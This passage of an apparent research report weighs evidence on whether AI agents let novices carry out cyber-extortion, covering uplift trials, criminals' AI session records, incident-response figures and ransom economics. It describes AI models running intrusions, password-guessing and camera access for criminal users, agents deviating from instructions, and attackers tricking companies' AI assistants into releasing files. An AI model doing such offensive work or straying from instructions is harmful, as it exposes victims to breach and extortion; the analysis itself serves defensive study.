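The AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial on hacking from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of a chain of tasks, between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants included novices and people with technical training, but no expert hackers. Half were given access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots, and the rest worked without AI tools.

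Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, despite having eight hours to work on them. On the easiest attack, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. These differences were generally not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

This is weak evidence either way on whether AI helped. Dividing 157 people by skill and access to AI leaves groups so small that a trial could easily miss a real effect. The 18-point gain, if real, would matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep beginners out.

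The figures on speed are harder to interpret. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and the people who succeed with AI may differ from those who succeed without it.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every step. A chatbot would plausibly have this effect because it can explain where to begin but leaves the user to carry out the later steps. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

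### The same attacks with an agent

The trial was out of date within a month of publication. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Claude Code had solved every challenge from the trial, in less than an hour each and for under $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

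The models were newer than those in the trial, and they ran as agents, so no person had to carry out their advice. The comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

This is the best evidence for Meyers' view. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has abilities that neither novices nor fairly advanced users could get from the chatbots of 2025. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to break into many systems with known, unpatched flaws, if they can't already.

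This test comes close to showing what a real novice could do, but that conclusion is still an inference. Researchers ran the agent, and they knew that each challenge had a solution. A beginner attacking a real company would not know whether there was a way in, and might give up or let the agent run for days against a system it could not enter. Nobody was defending the targets. In one instance, a model also used progress that a different model had already made, so some of the low times and costs may reflect that earlier work. RAND could settle much of this by repeating its trial with agents in place of chatbots.

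*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one IT professional who had never entered a hacking contest and who used an agent framework in a national one. It suggests that such tools may let beginners start by thinking about strategy, because the software organises details that would otherwise overwhelm them. But this beginner was already skilled with computers, and one person's experience does not show what the average novice would achieve.

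### When experts gain more than beginners

In a much larger contest, AI agents helped experienced teams most. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Each team had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The AI teams completed more challenges overall, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Some of the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops and nobody on the team knew how to redirect them, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*.

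Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that brought agents may have differed from the others from the start. Hack The Box also sells training, so it has an interest in showing that training still matters.

Even so, the results of the contest and RAND's agent test are compatible. When an agent can finish a task alone, beginners and experts get the same result, so beginners gain more. When it gets stuck, someone needs enough skill to notice and suggest a better approach. By April 2026 agents could finish RAND's challenges with almost no help, but they still needed direction on some of the contest problems. An attacker therefore probably needs much less skill to break into a neglected server than into a well-run company, and fewer targets will require skill as models improve.

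### What criminals' own records show

In August 2026, Talos published an analysis of records that some criminals had left of their work, including their prompts to AI coding tools and the software they had built. Talos used these records to judge how skilled many of the users were.

One of the least skilled users wanted a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic. This person seemed to understand little about programming but knew what the tool should do, and the model built a working version. The person also seemed to already control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could be used in attacks. But they had to go back to the model to fix every fault, and it increasingly objected to the work. Talos found the same limit among unsophisticated users in general. They could produce malicious software that technically worked, but had little ability to improve it.

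Many of the others were competent at one kind of work and weak at another. Talos rated the bulk-email operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but no better than intermediate at software development. The French-speaking operator who stole passwords and program code and a Turkish speaker who secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency were similarly uneven. At one point, 582 mining programs were connected to the Turkish speaker's system. This person used AI to manage servers, but the records do not show that AI helped build the mining operation.

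The case of a Brazilian Portuguese speaker shows how much AI can help someone with partial knowledge. Talos considered this person a junior-to-intermediate security tester, and some of the work may have been legitimate. The user knew the standard tools but had to ask how to run the code the AI had written. The AI ran more than 500 commands and did much of the testing itself. It helped try about 1.9 million passwords against one website, but none worked. A more experienced attacker might have looked for another way in much sooner.

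Persistence did not always make up for a lack of skill. In another case, a Chinese-speaking user supplied goals and occasional hints while the AI took more than 4,200 actions. The AI found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account, but failed to take control of a server.

The most capable users had built Hephaestus, a private attack framework that could run a campaign from research to lasting access without human action. Talos found that Hephaestus's operators had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos could not always tell whether people doing such work were criminals or hired security testers.

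These cases support Talos' conclusion, but they also show which skills AI can replace. Several users had weak programming skills but still ran large operations because they understood email, servers or intrusions well enough to tell the AI what they wanted. They could also recognise some bad results. For example, the bulk-email operator received a report showing that all 2,050 messages had been delivered. He or she knew this was implausible, but a beginner might have believed it.

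The sample is probably not typical. Talos had these records because their owners had made mistakes, so the sample likely missed the most careful attackers. It may also have missed many beginners who gave up before building anything. None of the cases was an extortion attack. Talos published its analysis only weeks after ARTEX appeared, and the novices it describes mostly had general-purpose coding tools rather than a framework that needs little more than a target.

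### What beginners want from a forum

The study of criminal forums by Hughes and colleagues fits this pattern. Skilled users gained most from AI coding tools, and they used them mainly to check errors and to replace the cheat sheets and borrowed code they had relied on before. A model that can write a new script is of limited use to a beginner who already has one that works.

Evidence from the forums also suggests that beginners have always lacked more than technical knowledge. Hughes and colleagues argue that people exaggerate the role of chatbots as hacking teachers, because newcomers value the friendships and sense of belonging they find in these communities as much as the instruction. Spending time with criminals may give someone both the intent to commit cybercrime and the contacts needed to profit from it. If so, software that removes the need for technical knowledge will produce fewer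 new extortionists than Meyers' remark implies.

This evidence is ageing quickly. The study describes early use of the technology and appeared in March 2026, before RAND tested agents and before ARTEX. Beginners who can get everything they need from a framework also have less reason to ask for help on a forum, where researchers would see their questions.

### Two young men in court

The best-known conviction of an apparent amateur who used AI predates today's agents. Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, Japan, made ransomware in March 2023 with the help of free AI tools. After his arrest the following year, police quoted him as saying that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI (The Japan Times, 2024). He was reportedly unemployed and said he wrote the code in under six hours (Protos, *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware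 with AI*). In October 2024, a Tokyo court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*).

Hayashi never used the ransomware, which was one reason the judge suspended his sentence, according to ChainCatcher's *A man in Japan was sentenced to three years in prison* (2024). He had the intent and a program but still needed a victim. The case is evidence that even the chatbots of early 2023 could help an amateur with one stage of the crime, locking systems, but not that they could get him through the other seven.

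Other young people carried out serious extortion before AI agents appeared in known cases. In October 2025 an American judge sentenced Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student at Assumption University in Massachusetts, to four years in prison for breaking into two companies and demanding ransoms. Lane had stolen millions of records, and the judge ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, according to *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. Lane's age is little evidence of his ability, since a student can be a skilled hacker, but his case is a reason not to assume that every young extortionist relied on AI.

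Courts also work slowly, so anyone convicted by late 2026 probably committed the crime before free attack frameworks existed. Convictions will therefore be a poor guide to the frameworks' effect for some time.

### Which barrier has fallen furthest?

Of the four meanings of a lower barrier, less time has the strongest evidence. Agents can correct their own errors in seconds, as in JADEPUFFER. Talos' records include long sessions in which a person supplied goals and AI did the work, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network in hours without human attention. The amount of time saved is uncertain, partly because no one has published how long a skilled person takes to attack Zero Energy. But faster work helps attackers at every skill level, so this conclusion does not depend on resolving the disagreement between Meyers and Talos.

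There is also good evidence that some attacks need fewer people, especially fewer programmers. The French-speaking operator and the bulk-email operator both used AI to produce software they would otherwise have had to buy or pay somebody to write. The evidence that AI can replace a whole extortion crew is weaker. It relies heavily on GTG-2002, a case in which Anthropic inferred that one person had worked alone.

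Running a model is clearly cheap, but the figure of $168 for a successful test excludes failed attempts, servers, purchased access and ransom laundering. No published extortion case gives a full budget, so there is no sound way to compare the total with what an attack cost before.

The evidence on knowledge has changed most during 2026. Agents have completed whole simulated attacks from instructions that required no expertise, which is strong evidence that they can help beginners. Yet most of the offenders known to have achieved much with AI already understood at least part of what they were doing. This pattern may weaken as beginners adopt newer tools. For now, Meyers is probably right about breaking into a neglected server, but an extortionist still has to judge whether the agent's work is good and turn the break-in into money.

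## Has AI increased the number of extortion attacks?

AI has probably increased the number of break-ins, but nobody has shown how many more extortion attacks it has caused. In October 2026, many firms that help hacking victims had more work than they could handle, and the industry largely blamed AI. But most of the firms' figures cover all kinds of hacking, not just extortion. The older measures of extortion conflict on how fast it is growing and whether victims are paying more often.

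### "Black October"

Security companies call that month "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about it, and most reported sharp rises in breaches (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Many put the increase between 30% and 100%, compared with either the same period in 2025 or the rest of 2026.

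| Firm | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds on October 2025 or a similar period |
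| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One was an American company facing a ransom demand. Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also described a surge but gave Reuters no numbers.

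Sophos and Huntress saw no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7 saw more, but the additional cases were minor. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

Rapid7's figures may be the most informative about extortion because they separate severe incidents from the rest. Stealing or encrypting a company's data would presumably count as severe. If so, extortion may not have risen among Rapid7's customers, even though minor break-ins multiplied. This would fit the evidence that agents can get into a neglected server more easily than their users can turn the access into money.

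The firms' figures can't simply be averaged. GuidePoint and Wiz counted requests for help, which rise when customers are frightened, even if no one has attacked them. A victim whom Sygnia turned away presumably called another firm, so one breach could add to several firms' totals. Counts of incidents can be too low, because a firm with no spare staff can't take on more cases when more victims call.

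Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, writes that the survey shows breaches "have doubled since last year". But doubling was the top of the range many firms gave, and some firms saw no increase.

The survey also covered breaches in general, and Black October included much that was not extortion. On the day Sygnia turned so many victims away, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) also counts among the month's events a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and AI agents that deviated from their instructions.

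The respondents were describing demand for services they sell, which is a reason to treat their answers with caution but not to dismiss them. Sophos and Huntress have the same commercial interest, yet they reported no rise.

The account is weakest on whether AI agents caused the increase. Experts told Reuters that freely available agents had made hackers much more effective, and the timing suggests a link, because criminals had been using ARTEX since August at the latest. But the survey doesn't report the share of cases in which a firm found evidence of an agent.

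Governments have also blamed AI for particular attacks. Kobie reports that Britain's prime minister said AI was used against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. Governments don't sell incident-response services, so their statements deserve some weight, but neither statement is evidence about ransom demands.

### Why responders ran short

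Incident responders find out how an intruder got in, remove the intruder and help restore the systems. They were short of time in October for several reasons, only one of which was an increase in attacks.

*The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Justin Timothy, a consultant at GuidePoint, was swamped even before Black October began with attacks by ransomware gangs that had just returned from a summer lull. A comparison with October 2025, unlike one with the 2026 average, allows for seasonal patterns of this kind.

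Then, on 21 October, several European governments took websites offline as a precaution against the PHP flaws, which researchers had found using AI. Companies wanted to know whether they were exposed. Samantha Lewis, who leads threat intelligence at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Responders would have had this work even if no criminal had attacked anyone.

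The PHP flaws also make an "AI-caused" attack harder to define. If a criminal later breaks into a website through one of them, AI has contributed to the crime by finding the flaw, even if a person carries out every step of the intrusion.

Each investigation also took more labour. Troy Bettencourt, who runs incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said that cases one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people, and that even the company's subcontractors had no spare capacity. This may explain why Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents. When every case takes longer, the industry can run out of staff without a matching rise in attacks.

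The shortage of responders could still make extortion more harmful. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which some victim organisations said they had paid because they could not remove the attackers from their systems. A company that cannot hire a responder is more likely to have this problem.

Criminal gangs may also be short of staff. Segal said that when the American company tried to pay its ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single anecdote, but it makes sense if AI has sped up break-ins while people still negotiate and collect the money.

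### Counting extortion directly

Better evidence would come from counts of extortion alone. Researchers have four main kinds, and each has its own bias.

Gangs name their victims and publish stolen files on web pages called leak sites. They mainly name victims who have not paid, so the number of victims named depends on how many pay as well as on how many attacks there are. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year and name every one that refuses to pay. If the share that pays falls from 40% to 20%, the number named rises by a third, from 600 to 800, even though the number of attacks stays the same. Gangs can also invent victims or list old ones again to look busier.

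A newcomer working alone with an agent might never set up a leak site. For example, no victim of GTG-2002 appears to have been named publicly. Leak-site counts therefore probably miss some of the criminals newly enabled by AI, which seriously limits their usefulness for this question.

Other researchers count attacks that victims or the press disclose. The security company BlackFog recorded 1,174 publicly disclosed incidents in 2025 and a 49% rise in ransomware, according to Digitalisation World's *The rising tide of ransomware*. The article attributes the increase to AI, but a count of incidents doesn't show what caused them. The number of disclosures also depends on what the law requires and how embarrassed the victims are.

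Security Boulevard's *Ransomware Victims up 389%, TTE in Less Than Two Days* (2026) reports a far larger increase, using a figure from the security company Fortinet. Increases of 49% and 389% are too far apart to measure the same thing. Trey Ford, an executive at the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Boulevard that criminals had built a "scalable business model" and that there are more incidents than are reported.

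*The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity reached new highs between July and September. Free attack frameworks may have contributed, but they did not start the trend. Attack numbers had already set a record in 2025, before ARTEX existed, and Beek described Rapid7's increase as a year-long climb.

Payment totals can fall while attacks increase, as happened in 2025, when Chainalysis traced $820 million, because they also depend on the share of victims who pay and the size of each payment. A few large ransoms also affect the total heavily. One payment the size of the $22 million that BlackCat received in 2024 would make up almost 3% of the 2025 total. Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record, which seems to make payment totals more reliable, but payments in Monero, or to addresses that nobody has linked to a gang, are easily missed.

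Payment rates vary even more. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 59% of the organisations surveyed in 2026 had paid, down from 69% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* gives 54%. Summerfield's *Ransomware continues to pose biggest cyber threat* reports that 24% of the victims helped by the consultancy S-RM paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. Coveware's record low of 15% applies only to victims of data theft without encryption.

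Much of this variation probably comes from who was sampled. Among Semperis' respondents, 69% had faced ransomware more than once in twelve months, and an organisation under repeated attack has more chances to pay. S-RM's and Coveware's figures come from organisations that sought professional help, which may make them less likely to pay. According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), more than 60% of S-RM's cases involved American companies, so its figures reflect where its clients are.

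Police and national agencies count the crimes that victims report. Many victims don't report them, especially if they have paid, and a new law or publicity campaign can raise the figures even when crime hasn't changed. Official statistics are most useful where reporting is compulsory. DLA Piper says Australia recently became the first country to require organisations to report ransom payments, but those reports still leave out victims who refuse to pay.

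Together, these measures indicate that extortion attacks likely increased in 2025 and 2026. They do not give a reliable rate of growth, and none records whether the attacker used AI.

### Where the 84% figure comes from

CBS News reported in October 2026 that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The story's headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, is a broader claim than its opening sentence.

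The number comes from Semperis, which sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to a network. Semperis states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". According to the survey, 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems.

These two figures add up to exactly 84%, so the headline number is most likely their sum, although Semperis does not describe it that way. If so, more than half of the 84% comes from attacks on the victims' AI. A criminal who tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over files may not be using any AI. The 40% figure is therefore the relevant one for judging whether criminals use AI.

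The 40% figure reflects only what victims believed. Pogorelec reports that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack. Few of them could have seen the attacker's computer, and even specialists at Sysdig and Bitdefender needed detailed records of commands and timings to argue that a model was involved. An "AI-based" attack might be anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent running the whole intrusion.

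The 40% is a share of victims, not of attacks, and most of the organisations had faced several attacks. Because the survey included only victims, it could not show whether attacks had become more common. The figure could have been 40% whether the number of attacks had doubled or halved.

Proofpoint, another security company, got a different result in a similar survey, in which 65% of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. The survey covered 953 security professionals in 12 countries, according to Sims, in *AI making ransomware attacks “significantly more successful” states Proofpoint*. This is hard for victims to judge, because they would have to know both whether the attacker used AI and how the attack would have gone without it.

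Proofpoint's own strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it, according to Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*. Proofpoint found that 47% of incidents began with a malicious link, and that 40% of attacks looked legitimate enough that employees didn't suspect them. AI can help with such deception, although criminals fooled employees for decades without it.

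### The withdrawn 80% claim

A similar number had circulated a year earlier with less evidence to support it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed in its subtitle that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked in a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and two worked at Safe Security, which sells security products.

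The precise figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) repeated it as a finding from "comprehensive, real-world data" and added that criminals were using AI agents to run whole campaigns.

Specialists sharply criticized the paper the following month. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that the paper cited advisories from America's cybersecurity agency as evidence, but none of them mentions AI. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also found references to malware that had been inactive for years, and could not tell how the researchers had decided that an attack involved AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods section.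 By 31 October MIT had taken the paper offline, and it gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

Because the method is unclear, this number can't be relied on. For example, researchers who label a gang as an AI user and count all its attacks as AI-enabled can reach a very high percentage without examining a single intrusion.

The dates are another reason for doubt, because the incidents took place in 2023 and 2024, before the first known extortion cases involving AI agents. Investigators might have missed some earlier cases, but they are very unlikely to have missed more than 2,000.

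The security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued more broadly that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He wrote that incident responders' data showed attackers getting in by the "classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. His conclusion was too strong even then, since Anthropic had described the British ransomware seller two months earlier.

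Beaumont's evidence effectively countered a paper's claim that AI was already dominant. But it doesn't justify dismissing AI's role now, because an agent can use a stolen password or an old flaw just as a person can. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. A list of how attackers got in may therefore look much the same whether or not they used AI.

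### What would separate AI's effect from other causes

A rise in AI-enabled attacks does not necessarily mean that the total number of attacks has risen. CrowdStrike reported that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). If a gang that breaks into 100 companies a year starts using a model to write its phishing emails and still breaks into 100 companies, the number of AI-enabled attacks rises by 100 but the number of victims stays the same. To measure AI's effect, researchers need to estimate how many attacks would have happened without it.

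Other factors could also have increased extortion over the same period. To explain attacks in Australia's region, DLA Piper cites companies that moved to cloud services before they could secure them, stricter privacy laws that make stolen data more useful for extortion, and new gangs looking for less mature markets. S-RM's ransomware cases in Australia rose by 27% in a year. Supply-chain attacks make the cause of an increase harder to identify, because one break-in at a supplier can produce many victims.

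Responders could improve the evidence with fairly little effort by recording for every case whether it involved a ransom demand, how the attacker got in, and whether the traces suggested an agent, suggested a person or were inconclusive. Inconclusive cases would probably be the largest group, but publishing their number would discourage people from treating guesses as measurements. If the firms in the Reuters survey had recorded these facts, they could have said how much of October's increase was extortion.

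The release of ARTEX also allows a rough test, because the tool is good at finding overlooked systems that are open to the internet. If free frameworks caused much of the increase, extortion that began with a break-in to such a system should have grown faster since August than extortion that began with a phishing email. Researchers would have to analyze attacks through the PHP flaws separately, because those flaws gave every attacker a new way in.

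The best recent survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), was too early to measure the effect of ARTEX. Between January and March 2026, Sophos asked 2,158 victims about the previous 12 months. Exploited vulnerabilities had been the most common cause of ransomware attacks for three years, but they no longer were. This is mild evidence that agents hunting for software flaws were not yet driving ransomware in 2025. A repeat of the survey in early 2027 would cover the months in which criminals had ARTEX.

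AI providers also have data that could help answer this question. They could compare the dates when banned users targeted particular organisations with the dates of known extortion attacks, though this would miss criminals who run open-weight models.

The most revealing evidence might again come from the criminals' own records. If a gang that had adopted AI agents had its database leaked, as LockBit did, the records could show how many victims each affiliate attacked before and after the gang adopted them, and whether its new recruits could have done the work without AI.

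## How do cheaper attacks change whom criminals target and what they earn?

Nobody knows how many extra extortion attacks AI has caused, but it has probably reduced at least the working time each attempt takes. Most attempts fail, so the few ransoms that criminals collect have to cover the cost of all the failures. If each attempt costs less, criminals could profit from attacking victims who previously weren't worth targeting.

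### The smallest worthwhile ransom

Let c be the cost of one attempt, s the chance that it leads to a successful intrusion, and q the chance that the victim then pays. Let h be the cost of handling a paying victim, which includes negotiating, supplying a working key and laundering the money. On average, a criminal needs 1/(s × q) attempts to get one payment. The smallest ransom that covers the costs is therefore:

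c/(s × q) + h

Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 5%, q is 25% and h is $20,000. Out of 80 attempts, four succeed and one victim pays, so that victim's ransom has to cover the cost of all 80 attempts as well as the handling.

| Cost of one attempt (invented) | Smallest worthwhile ransom | Handling as a share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $420,000 | 5% |
| $500 | $60,000 | 33% |
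| $50 | $24,000 | 83% |

Attacking a firm that could pay at most $100,000 is not worthwhile when an attempt costs $5,000, but it is at $500. Further savings on break-ins matter less and less. Even if break-ins cost nothing, a ransom below $20,000 would lose money unless handling victims also became cheaper. An AI negotiator would therefore make a large difference to a gang only if its break-ins were already cheap.

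The formula gives the smallest payment at which an attempt breaks even, but it doesn't show which victims a gang will prefer. If a gang collects $420,000 from a large company when an attack succeeds, and the cost of an attempt falls from $5,000 to $500, the gang goes from breaking even to an average profit of $4,500 per attempt. It has no reason to switch to smaller firms unless large ones are scarce or better defended, or other gangs reach them first.

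The formula also assumes that a gang has time for every victim. According to Claims Journal, one gang told an American company it was too busy to take its ransom and promised to return "when we have capacity". Another break-in is worth little to a gang that busy. If it can handle 40 victims a year and breaks into 400, it should choose the 40 that can pay most, so cheaper attacks would make it more selective. Small firms would then have more to fear from newcomers with time to spare, or from gangs that automate their negotiations, than from busy gangs.

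### What a gang's costs might be

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the best public attempt to replace invented numbers with estimates. It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack. The baseline estimates, which draw on industry reports, police figures and expert reviews, assume that AI gives attackers no real help.

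They then asked how each number would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Collecting so many estimates from people takes weeks or months, so the researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds for all nine kinds of attack. Finally, they combined the answers in thousands of random draws to produce a range of outcomes.

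The human experts considered double extortion by groups of about ten people against firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. Murray and colleagues' best guess was that each group makes 200 attempts a year without AI. About 6.4% succeed technically, 30% of those victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. That gives each group about 13 successful attacks, four payments and $2.1 million a year. Victims lose far more, because recovery costs about $650,000 per successful attack whether or not the firm pays.

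On these figures, a group gets one payment for every 52 attempts. The cost of an attempt is much less certain. Murray and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, though they doubt how well it fits a group of this kind. Spread over 200 attempts a year, that is $6,000 an attempt, which makes the smallest worthwhile ransom about $310,000. But they also estimate that an attempt takes one person about five days, and they put a Russian specialist's salary at $30,000 a year. At that salary, an attempt costs roughly $600 in wages, and the smallest worthwhile ransom is about $31,000 before other costs.

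The two results imply very different effects of AI. If an attempt used to cost $6,000, cheaper attempts could make many more firms worth attacking, but if it cost only $600, most of those firms were already worth attacking. The $600 figure may be too low, since skilled criminals could earn more in five days than someone on a $30,000 salary.

Murray and colleagues concluded that people's time, especially the hours spent moving through a network by hand, limited the number of attacks, and that money did not. AI might therefore increase attacks mainly by freeing that time, which is also the kind of help to attackers that has the strongest evidence.

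### Are the victims getting smaller?

Extortionists commonly attacked small and medium-sized firms long before anyone reported one using an AI agent. Murray and colleagues cite 2023 figures in which 70% of attacked companies had revenue below $100 million and only 8% had more than $1 billion. Coveware put the average victim at 231 employees at the end of 2023 and 228 in early 2025. These figures are too old to show the effect of agents or free attack frameworks.

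There is little newer evidence on victim size. South Korean police accuse seven people of using AI tools for extortion and demanding an average of only several thousand dollars per victim. Such demands would be unprofitable at the hypothetical handling cost of $20,000, so the ring must have expected to handle its victims for much less, perhaps with simple threats and little negotiation. Its demands fit the prediction that cheap attacks reach small victims. But this is one case, and the police have not shown that the ring would have ignored these victims without AI.

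Murray and colleagues' model also predicted that AI would increase both the number of groups attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them, but would hardly change either number for large firms. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move up to larger, better-defended companies.

The comparison with large firms relies entirely on the simulated experts' estimates, some of which were odd. They predicted that AI as good as that of October 2025 would slightly reduce the total harm to large firms, on the grounds that unreliable tools would hinder attackers. The reduction came partly from the narrow ranges around the estimates. Models have since broken into a hardened test network without help, so the prediction for large firms is probably too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

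### What determines the size of a ransom?

The simulated experts strongly agreed that AI would leave the size of each ransom mostly unchanged, which would limit the effect of cheaper attacks on victims' budgets. In their view, a ransom depends on how much money the victim has, whether its backups work and what its insurer advises, and an attacker who is already competent cannot change much of that. They thought that going from the AI of October 2025 to AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise the most likely number of groups from 12 to 18 but leave the most likely ransom at about $625,000.

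The nine human experts disagreed about whether AI would lead to larger ransom demands. Some argued that gangs already base demands on what a company can afford, and that asking for more may put it out of business. Others thought AI could help criminals find more damaging material or make crueller threats, such as threatening to harm a hospital's patients. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Some expected it to write more persuasive messages, especially for criminals with poor English. Others pointed out that many companies decide whether to pay by policy and can get help from professional negotiators.

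The argument about affordability seems stronger for the size of the ransom than for whether a victim pays. Extortionists were reading victims' bank statements and insurance policies before AI, so AI might help them find the right price sooner without making it much higher. It could have a larger effect on whether a victim pays, because an alarming account of the stolen files could frighten someone who would otherwise refuse. Neither effect has been measured in real cases.

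The human experts expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and one gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. This disagreement is a good reason to treat the model as a list of the factors that matter rather than a forecast.

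### New groups, old names

Coker reports that Bob McArdle of TrendAI expects the number of ransomware groups to grow in 2027 because AI will make attacks easier to carry out. McArdle also expects large groups to make frequent "hostile takeovers" of small ones to get their technology or affiliates.

The workshop Murray and colleagues held a year earlier raised some reasons to doubt the first forecast. Several experts thought the hardest part of joining the business was getting accepted as an affiliate, not learning the technical work. LockBit, for example, had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, particularly in countries with weak policing. The sceptics answered that victims take threats from an unknown group less seriously.

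The break-even formula shows how much a gang's reputation could be worth. Suppose an established gang and a newcomer both spend $500 on an attempt and succeed 5% of the time, but 25% of the gang's victims pay and only 5% of the newcomer's do. With the same $20,000 handling cost, the gang needs a ransom of at least $60,000 and the newcomer needs $220,000. These numbers are also invented, but the difference may explain why cheap break-ins could produce many new groups that earn very little, and why a large group might want to absorb them, since it could collect from victims who would not pay a newcomer.

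LockBit's decline offers some evidence that extortionists earn less when their reputation suffers. Police disrupted the group in February 2024, and Murray and colleagues cite average payments to its affiliates of about $30,000 that year and $5,000 in 2025. The affiliates may have lost skilled colleagues as well as credibility, so reputation may not explain the whole drop.

An increase in the number of ransomware groups in 2027 would not prove McArdle right about its cause. By one count that Murray and colleagues cite, the number of active groups had already risen by 40%, from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. Police action can also raise the number, even without AI, by scattering the members of large groups into many small ones.

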